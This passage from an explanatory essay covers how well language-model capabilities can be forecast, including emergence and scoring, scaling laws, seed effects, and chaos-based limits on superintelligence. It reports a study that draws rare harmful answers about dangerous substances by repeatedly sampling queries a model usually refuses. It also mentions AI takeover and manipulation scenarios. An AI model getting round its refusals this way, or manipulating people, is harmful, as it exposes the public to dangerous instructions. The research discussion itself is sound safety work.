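They tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. First they kept the models' answers but changed the score to the number of symbol changes needed to correct each answer. Performance then improved steadily instead of jumping. Next they returned to the all-or-nothing score and wrote more test questions. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so it can look incapable when it isn't. With enough questions, every model in the family did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies.

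Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under one of two scores. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model ranked the correct option first. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models by the squared error in their probabilities, the jumps they had picked out disappeared. They also produced apparent emergence in networks that process images by choosing a strict score.

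This is a convincing account of why the addition curve looks the way it does, but the jump is still real for a user who needs the whole answer. A payment with nine of the ten digits right in the account number does not reach the intended person. If each symbol has a 0.99 probability of being right, a program of 1,000 symbols will be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. At 0.999, it will be entirely right 37% of the time.

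The figures for long answers are rough because the symbols are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one missed carry can make several digits of a sum wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that errors accumulate along an answer at a rate that depends on how its tokens are correlated, and that each task has a maximum reliability that no model of any size can exceed. If so, some users may need more reliability than scaling can provide.

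Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even in small models whose accuracy was close to chance. They answered that a lack of partial credit can't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, and still found a sudden rise on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review the dispute and conclude that continuous scores smooth out only some of the jumps. They would prefer to settle the question by looking inside the models for the kind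 of short, predictive description that Krakauer and colleagues require.

Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth scores after the abilities had appeared. To get early warning from such a score, a forecaster must choose the right task and the right score beforehand.

### Extending a curve that has begun to rise

Developers want a scaling law for each task they care about. A common approach is to forecast the loss from the amount of computing, then the task score from the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked the second step on 46 tasks from an earlier study. The score followed the expected curve closely on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it rose and then fell, got worse as the loss improved, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

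The results also depended on choices that look unimportant. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational questions. RedPajama seemed better when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, one group's models improved in an orderly way while the scores of another's rose and fell, possibly because the two groups set up the test differently. In one case the lack of a trend was misleading because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

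A later study was more successful. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and forecast accuracy directly from the amount of computing, C:

−ln(accuracy) = A/Cᵃ

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the accuracy so that random guessing scored zero. The formula has the same form as the one Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain the jumps, with computing in place of model size. If each tenfold increase in computing halves the left-hand side, accuracy will rise from 37% to 61% and then to 78%.

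Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law to their smaller models and used it to forecast the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. Across 12 well-known tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The direct method also did better than the two-stage method, in which errors from both stages add up.

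The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in a consistent way and chose 12 popular tests, while Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks as they found them and warned that better techniques might overcome the problems. More importantly, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law without the models that scored within five percentage points of guessing, whose results were too noisy. Their method therefore forecasts how fast an ability will improve once a model has begun to show it. This is easier to forecast, and the forecasts can extend to models trained with far more computing. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its computing, although some individual problems did not follow the trend.

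### Forecasts from models that still fail

Snell and colleagues tried the harder problem, in which every available model still does no better than chance. They used *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning lets a model begin to succeed at a task when its original loss is still too high for ordinary prompting to work, and with more examples, even weaker models begin to succeed. The idea was to measure how the loss at which success begins changes with the number of examples, then estimate what it would be with almost none.

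They described each curve as flat until the loss falls to some value E, then rising in a straight line. For fine-tuning on D examples, they found that

E = k × (ln D)ᵃ + C

where k, a and C are numbers fitted to the data. They fitted this to snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different stages of its training. To forecast ordinary prompting, they set D to the handful of examples that a user would include in a prompt. They then checked the answer against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters that could do the tasks.

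On all four tests the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their standard for success. They then left out the more advanced snapshots to find out how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the computing needed for the ability to emerge, but on CommonsenseQA and a grammar test it needed models that had used roughly half. This gives forecasters useful but limited warning. The largest GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test and the largest PaLM, with eight times the computing, passed it, so a forecaster might have needed more warning than the method has yet given.

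Snell and colleagues also made a forecast about APPS, a difficult programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved fewer than 0.2% of the problems. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

Another approach is to look for an earlier-forming part of the network that an ability depends on. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "Anna Karenina" has appeared earlier in a text, a model with this ability predicts "Karenina" after the next "Anna". This first requires a component that tracks which token came before each one. Induction can appear at different times in otherwise identical models, or never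 appear in small ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found this for a simple repetition task. In 30 small models, Howe used the time when the component formed to predict when induction would follow. The models formed the component in almost exactly the same order as they developed induction, and the typical lead time was about 15% of the training run.

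Howe then designed a case to defeat the method. He used an artificial language in which the component was useful for another reason, and he prevented the models from learning induction. The component still formed, and the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule that combined the component with other evidence gave no false alarms. The study is a small, single-author preprint, and the method works only for abilities whose precursors someone has already identified.

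### One answer in a million

The methods above forecast a model's usual performance. But a model in public use may answer billions of queries, so its developers may also want to know whether even one of them will make it do something harmful. A test of a thousand queries could easily miss it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses almost every time may occasionally get an answer. They estimated the probability of an answer for each query and looked at the highest values. These probabilities show how close the test came to producing a behaviour even if it never occurred, in which case the Good–Turing estimate would be zero.

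They found that −log p for the most dangerous query tends to fall as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is one in 100 million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. In base 10, −log p has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with the next hundredfold increase, the highest probability among a million queries will be one in 100. In practice, they fitted the law to the ten highest probabilities in a test.

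Jones and colleagues tried this on queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, they came that close in 72% of cases. Low forecasts give false reassurance, and theirs were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

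Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. But all these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't, and people who want harmful instructions will change their queries if the first ones fail.

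### A steady index and a sudden score

In 2026, average performance was still improving smoothly while individual results changed abruptly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score on this index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, about 16 points a year, which was close to its earlier trend.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By July the foundation had recorded a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the same standard setup. Someone who extended the trend of Epoch's index in March would have been about right on the index, but could not have worked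 out the ARC-AGI-3 scores from it.

The average score across many tests can be predictable even when jumps on individual tests are not. For example, models might go from failing completely to passing completely on each of 20 tests within a single month. If one such jump happens every three months, the average rises five points a quarter for five years. A forecaster could predict that average very well without knowing which test models would pass next.

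Scoring may account for part of the jump. According to *Schema* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the system took and squaring the result, up to a small bonus. Later levels count for more. A system that finished every level with ten times as many actions as a person would score only 1%. With 1.26 times as many, it would score 63%. A system that could not finish the levels would also score close to zero, so the totals alone don't show how much of the rise came from solving new levels and how much from solving them with fewer actions.

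Forecasting when a model will reach a given level of ability takes more than one reliable trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 AI systems. Developers keep the parameters of 27 of these systems private, and the paper found no estimate of the computing used to train 19 of those 27. Only seven of the 62 had both a computing estimate and a *time horizon* from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Seven systems from one period are a weak basis for a law relating training computing to time horizon.

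The tests also change. When METR revised its tasks, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, across the seven systems Costa compared. A forecaster who joined the old figures to the new ones would mistake some of the change in the test for progress in AI. METR also produced 52 of the 71 measurements, so the record depends heavily on one source. Costa calls his selection a sample and not a complete survey, and he does not conclude that forecasting is impossible.

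### Abilities nobody has listed

All of these methods begin with a task that someone has named, so none of them could have helped a developer predict an ability that no one had named. Snell and colleagues needed training examples of the task, Jones and colleagues needed a way to recognise the behaviour, and Howe needed to know which component came first.

Ganguli and colleagues think that developers and users may be unaware of most of what a trained model can do, because an ability can stay hidden until somebody happens to type the right input. There are far too many inputs to try them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play, but players found that the right inputs could still get it to discuss any subject.

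Researchers can add to the list of tasks they use to test models. BIG-Bench invited many people to contribute tasks, and Ganguli and colleagues tested models on recommending products or other items to users. Larger models did better, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. Such searches do find abilities, but someone has to think of each task first. Wei and colleagues suggest starting with the tasks that the largest models still fail. This is sensible advice for predicting which task on a list models will master next, but it doesn't help researchers predict abilities that the list doesn't cover.

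### Abilities that the usual test does not bring out

A model may also fail a listed task that it could do with a different prompt. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the model is led to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that this improved LaMDA's results on mathematical word problems once the model was large enough, at about 10²³ training operations. The model's parameters were the same with either kind of prompt, so anyone who had tested it only with the older kind would have underestimated what it could already do.

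Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of solving a programming problem at least once rises predictably with the number of tries. Their forecasts for larger models and more tries were off by less than three percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues got useful instructions by repeating queries that a model usually refused. The model's training had made such answers rare but had not removed its ability to give them.

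The software around a model also affects what it can do. The ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, it also tested the model with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and the score was 99.9%. Both scores are correct for the conditions tested, so a claim about what a language model can do has to specify the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts.

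A model may fail many times only because nobody has yet found the right prompt. Fine-tuning is a more thorough search, but its results are harder to interpret. When a fine-tuned model succeeds, the extra training may have uncovered an existing ability or taught the model a new one. Snell and colleagues do not know which explains their results.

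## Whether the two kinds of unpredictability can be kept apart

Fine-tuning a model to discover its abilities also changes the model, which blurs the line between where a system will go and what it can do. Other cases blur that line too. But if the distinction is sound, a forecaster should be able to predict either one while failing to predict the other. The table gives an example of each combination.

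| System | Can she follow its path? | Can she list what it can do? |
|---|---|---|
| A pendulum clock | Yes | Yes |
| A double pendulum | Not for long | Yes |
| The Game of Life from a known start | Yes | No |
| Biological evolution | No | No |

### Why each system belongs where it does

A clock's mechanism gives the pendulum a small push at each swing to replace the energy lost to friction. If someone bumps the pendulum, it soon returns to its usual swing. A clock that gains ten seconds a day is about an hour fast after a year. The error grows only in proportion to time, so the owner can allow for it. The clock can only keep time, run fast or slow, or stop.

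A double pendulum is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. If someone releases it from high up, its motion is chaotic. But the law of energy still limits what it can do. Take two light rods of equal length with equal weights at their ends, and release them from rest with the upper rod at an angle A from hanging straight down and the lower rod at an angle B. The lower rod can turn right over only if

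2 cos A + cos B ≤ 1

and the upper rod only if the same sum is −1 or less. With both rods horizontal at the start, the sum is 0. The lower rod may therefore turn over, but the upper rod never will, however long the pendulum tumbles. A list of all its repeating motions would be much harder to make, so the "yes" in the table applies only to broad kinds of motion.

In the Game of Life, by contrast, a forecaster who knows the starting pattern can compute the path, but the list of known behaviors keeps growing. Conway guessed in 1970 that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered $50 to anyone who could prove or disprove it. A team led by Bill Gosper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disproved the guess and won the prize that year by finding the glider gun. In 2023, enthusiasts found patterns that repeat every 19 steps and every 41 steps, the last two periods without a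 known example. Because the game can run any program, no general method could complete the list.

In evolution, chance mutations affect which lineages survive, and nobody can list all the functions that organs may acquire. Biologists can still foresee some of them, such as use as a gas-filled float, so the unpredictability of these functions is also a matter of degree.

A system's classification can change if the forecaster's information changes or if the system is allowed a different range of states. A double pendulum that makes only small swings is as regular as two ordinary pendulums. In the Game of Life, a forecaster who is unsure about a few starting squares may be unable to predict either the path or the repertoire. In evolution, chance can make a path unpredictable even without chaos.

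### One run and every run

A critic might reply that a repertoire is just the set of all trajectories a system can follow. Someone who could predict every trajectory would have nothing left to discover, so there would be only one kind of unpredictability.

That is true for Laplace's demon, once someone has given it the concepts it needs. Human forecasters have only partial evidence, and evidence that helps answer one question may be useless for the other. The energy condition rules out certain motions of the double pendulum in every run, but it doesn't help predict where the rods will be in ten seconds. An accurate simulation of one run gives their position but doesn't show what would happen if the pendulum were released differently.

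Repeated trials reduce uncertainty about what a system can do, but they don't remove it. If a researcher tries 1,000 random starts and never sees a certain behaviour, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such starts produce it. This is because a behaviour with a 0.3% chance per start would turn up at least once in 1,000 starts about 95% of the time. She could still miss something much rarer, such as the checkerboard in Schelling's model.

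The critic is therefore right about what a repertoire consists of. But where a system will go and what it can do are still separate questions as long as people can know the answer to one and not the other.

### The first hurricane

In March 2004 a hurricane struck southern Brazil, the first recorded in the South Atlantic. It is not obvious whether this was a new kind of weather or only a new place in the atmosphere's state space. A weather model describes the air by its temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at each point on a grid, and the model's state space already included the combination of values that made up the storm. A list of Brazil's weather types would not have included hurricanes, but a list for the whole planet would have.

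In *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), the physicist James Crutchfield argued that when scientists report that a new pattern has formed, its newness usually depends on an outside observer, who picks it out from regularities they already know how to recognise. He proposed two ways to reduce this dependence.

One approach is to ask whether the system itself uses the pattern. Traders in a market produce prices by buying and selling, and then respond to those prices, so the prices have a function inside the market whether or not an economist observes them. Crutchfield called this *intrinsic emergence*.

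His other test concerns the length of the description. Suppose an observer of the logistic map notes each year only whether the population is above or below one half. A simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can reproduce a cycle of two, four or eight years. At r ≈ 3.57, where chaos begins, such a machine needs more and more states as the observer examines longer stretches of the record. A richer type of machine, with expandable memory, has a finite description. This gives the observer a reason other than his own surprise to change how he describes the system.

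Both tests still require someone to choose what to record, so the boundary between a new kind and a new place depends on how the system is described. A forecaster should fix that description before the event. This is easier for capabilities than for types of weather, where people may argue about what counts as a hurricane, because a task comes with a test, such as checking whether bacteria grow on a certain food.

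### Twelve populations and one that learned to eat citrate

The path a system takes can also determine what it ends up able to do. If a small early difference determines which capabilities arise, perhaps nobody can forecast those capabilities without forecasting the path.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he bred twelve lines of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Each day, researchers move some of the bacteria in each line into fresh broth, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The broth contains a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate, which the ancestor could not use in these conditions. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the citrate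 to a 1950 recipe, where it made penicillin deadlier to bacteria. Later laboratories kept the recipe although they no longer needed the extra citrate.

After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, cells in one population began to use a small part of the citrate. By 33,000 generations, some of their descendants could use all of it and took over the population. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) notes that no further citrate users arose in the experiment over another 20 years.

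Such an event might be a rare accident that could have happened at any time, or it might depend on what had happened earlier. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that biologists use "contingency" for both. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) recounts how the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined testing the role of history by replaying the tape of life. Nobody can do this for the whole planet, but in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) did it for bacteria in a flask by reviving frozen samples from different dates and letting them evolve again.

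The population's earlier evolution had made the ability to use citrate more likely to arise. Restarts from frozen bacteria rarely produced citrate users, even after months. They did so only with bacteria frozen at 20,000 generations or later, and more often with bacteria frozen close to the original event. If the ability had been equally unlikely at all times, restarts from early and late dates should have succeeded about equally often.

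Leon and colleagues then tested how the effect of the decisive mutation depended on the bacteria that carried it. The mutation copied a stretch of DNA and put a citrate transporter gene under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. They inserted one copy of this arrangement into bacteria from different dates and let them compete against bacteria without it. In the strain where the ability to use citrate had originally evolved, the change gave an advantage of about 2%. In the original ancestor the advantage was about 1%, close to the smallest they could measure. But the change was harmful in 11 of the 23 other strains they tested, and in five of those 11 it cut competitive fitness by more than 20%.

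Leon and colleagues conclude that early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria with more useful mutations. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Citrate use could spread only after other mutations had restored its small benefit and competition had eased.

Even here, whether the bacteria did something of a new kind depends on how we describe it. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, calls the inability to use citrate when oxygen is present a defining trait of the species, and by that standard they did. A geneticist could equally say that they switched on an old gene in new conditions.

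Chance mutations drove the differences between flasks, so the experiment does not show that chaos determines capabilities. But a forecaster faces a similar difficulty, because small early events determined what the bacteria could do 20,000 generations later.

The capability itself may still have been foreseeable. In 2016 Minnich, Hovde and Dustin Van Hofwegen reported growing *E. coli* with citrate and very little other food. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, and the first necessary mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations. Changing the conditions therefore quickly showed that *E. coli* can evolve this ability, but which of Lenski's populations would evolve it, and when, depended on their histories.

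### Random seeds and the abilities of neural networks

Training a neural network also has a path. Its state is mainly the network's current parameters, which change with each training step. Developers set the starting parameters and the order of the training data partly at random, using a number called a *seed*. The final parameters determine what the finished network can do, so "Which abilities will this run produce?" is both a path question about the training and a repertoire question about the finished network.

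Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested how much the seed matters. In one experiment they trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, models that could add the longer numbers and models that mostly could not. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose fairly steadily, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a gradual rise, depending on the seed.

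Strict scoring, which explains some apparent jumps in ability, does not fully explain this split. Zhao and colleagues also measured the largest loss on any token in an answer, a score that changes smoothly, and still found two groups.

A similar split appeared in Qwen2.5, a larger model with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so the researchers randomly reset part of its upper layers 80 times and trained each version further. When a tenth of the training data came from the MMLU exam, one group of models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached about that level or better with every seed. This is evidence that the seed can decide whether a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions,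 but not that it decides how much the model knows about the exam's 57 subjects.

In their clearest example, they trained networks to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong one based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored zero, although all the networks had the same design and the same mix of training data. Because the training examples fitted both rules, which one a network learned depended partly on the seed.

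*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that some small models never learn a simple repetition task. It compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, and all ten models learned the task at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters. So even when chance determines whether a small model acquires an ability, a forecaster may be able to predict with some confidence that larger ones will.

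Average results depend less on the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs, ten at each of the same five sizes. Average performance and the stages of learning were similar across seeds, apart from two unusual runs of the largest model. But models that differed only in their seed did not always give the same answers to the same questions, and their averages were similar partly because these differences cancelled out. Their agreement at the end of training was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

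In an ordinary training run, many random influences act at once. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a single small change. They made two identical copies of an image classifier, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final parameters. If the loss rose between the endpoints, the two networks had settled on different solutions.

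Changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to make two otherwise identical networks reach different solutions. After 0.5% of the training, changes of the same size had much less effect. Training was sensitive to small changes but not chaotic in the strict sense, because the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially and training eventually settles instead of repeatedly returning to earlier regions. The small-scale differences barely affected one broad measure of ability, since the networks in these experiments classified between 88% and 90% of new pictures correctly.

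Kwok and colleagues show that training paths can diverge while the broad capability stays the same, but Zhao and colleagues show that some abilities depend on the path. The causal objection is therefore partly right. To predict what a particular network will be able to do, a forecaster may have to treat its training as an uncertain path. She can still ask separately whether any seed produces the ability and what share of seeds do.

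### From unpredictable weather to unpredictable capabilities

Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in three weeks because small errors grow, even though they know that rain is possible. People sometimes argue that nobody can therefore predict what an AI system will be able to do in three years, which may be true but does not follow.

A forecast of capabilities may fail because nobody has named the relevant task, found the right prompt or worked out what follows from the system's rule. None of these failures has anything like a Lyapunov exponent. People may foresee a capability decades ahead, as they did with a computer chess champion, or fail to notice it in a model they already use.

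Studies of random seeds show a narrower link between the two kinds of unpredictability. If training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different abilities, uncertainty about the path of training leads to uncertainty about what the resulting model can do. This is a reason to assign a probability to an ability, but people may still be able to list that ability in advance as a possibility.

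### Whether chaos puts a ceiling on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, draw a different conclusion from chaos. They consider a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power and memory but must still obey the laws of physics. Many skills depend on predicting the future, but chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, because quantum physics prevents anyone from removing the last atom-sized error in a measurement. In Heninger's simplified pinball game, no intelligence can predict the ball's path beyond about twelve bounces.

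Better instruments help very little in predicting a chaotic system. A superintelligence cannot always use long-run averages instead, because in some systems these averages depend on the starting state or themselves change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable in this way, because single nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically.

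The case that chaos limits what an agent can do is strongest for plans that need a long chain of exact predictions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a series of events that ends with factories built to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan such a series if the events had to pass through a chaotic system for long enough without further intervention.

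An agent can often accomplish a task without predicting the path that leads to it, because it can avoid the chaos, damp it or keep correcting for it. Heninger and Johnson write that without better predictions to plan on, "intelligence becomes much less useful", but this argument goes too far if applied to every skill.

Pinball is an example of avoiding chaos. Heninger observed that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it predictably. They try to keep the ball away from the disks, so they don't need to know where it would be after twelve bounces between them.

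Damping can work without any measurement. A pendulum balanced upside down falls over at the slightest disturbance. But if its rod is 20 cm long and its pivot vibrates up and down by 1 cm each way, it will stay upright once the vibration exceeds about 32 cycles a second, without anyone having to know which way it was about to fall.

Correction works even in the logistic map. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic, but a population of exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744, would never change. The map multiplies a small deviation from this value by about −1.9 each year, so a nearby population soon moves away. Suppose a manager can measure the population each year and change r by up to 0.1. Raising r by a small amount c adds about 0.19c to the next year's population. If the population is d above the steady value, she can cancel the next year's deviation of −1.9d by raising r by 10d.

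She starts making adjustments once the population comes within 0.01 of the steady value. From 0.750, the population would go to 0.731, 0.766, 0.698 and 0.822 without her adjustments, but with them it goes to 0.743 and then 0.744. Even if every measurement is wrong by up to 0.001, she can keep the population within about 0.002 of the steady value for as long as she continues. If she made no adjustments, a single measurement accurate to a millionth would let her forecast the population for only a few dozen years. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke introduced this way of controlling chaos in 1990. It works because a system's sensitivity to small disturbances also makes it respond strongly to small corrections.

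The method works only if the manager observes the population often and can influence it, and if she stops, the chaos returns. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do every day. Likewise, someone trying to manipulate a person with a single sentence may be unable to predict its effects a month later, but someone who talks to that person every day can see what worked and adjust.

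An agent's goals can also make an outcome predictable when its actions are not. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a game between Garry Kasparov, who had recently been the world's top-rated chess player, and a much weaker opponent. Yudkowsky could not predict Kasparov's moves, because if he could, he would have been able to play as well himself. But he could confidently predict that Kasparov would win, because many different sequences of moves lead to a win and a strong player adapts to whatever the opponent does. The standard rating formula uses only the players' ratings, and it predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 91% of the game points on average.

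This is a good reply to anyone who infers from unpredictable steps that the result must be unpredictable too. It is less helpful for predicting what an unfamiliar agent will achieve. Chess has a fixed goal, and ratings summarise many earlier games, but a forecaster may have no such record for a new AI system and may not know its goal.

Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks could be done much better than humans do them, and they do not claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. AI Impacts also thinks it unlikely that people with the help of narrow AI could effectively compete with a superintelligence. A general ceiling near the human level would require evidence that people have already found most of what is predictable or controllable in the world, and chaos theory does not provide it. People can farm and fly aeroplanes without being able to forecast the weather three weeks ahead.

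### Different remedies

The two kinds of unpredictability call for different work, even when they occur in the same system.

| Remedy | If the path is uncertain | If the repertoire is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Better measurement of the present state | Extends the forecast | Usually adds little |
| Many runs from similar starts | Give probabilities and reveal when a forecast is unreliable | Miss behaviour that needs a very different start |
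| Frequent correction | Keeps errors small | Helps only with behaviour that the controller can detect |
| Theory of the rule | May give long-run averages | May prove that a behaviour is possible or impossible |
| Deliberate search | Adds little to a forecast of the next run | Can find an example, which settles that a behaviour is possible |
| Trials in varied conditions | Help if future conditions vary too | Can reveal behaviour that ordinary conditions conceal |

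Using the remedy for one kind of unpredictability on the other can create false confidence. The 50 runs of a weather forecast all begin close to today's weather. If they agree, next Tuesday is probably predictable, but the atmosphere may still be able to produce storms that appear in none of the runs. Similarly, Lenski's twelve flasks showed how often citrate use evolves in one kind of broth. When the food was varied in the 2016 experiment, citrate use evolved within weeks, although it had not evolved in eleven of those flasks in decades.

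A developer who can afford 80 small training runs faces the same choice. She could train one design with 80 random seeds and get a good estimate of how often it acquires a known ability. Or she could train 80 combinations of design and data once each. She would then be more likely to find an ability she had not expected, but she would learn little about how reliably any one combination produces it.

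Training the largest models repeatedly is usually too expensive, so developers may have only one run to study. If a fifth of random seeds would produce a certain ability, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it. Ten runs would reduce that chance to about 11%, provided that someone tests for the ability.
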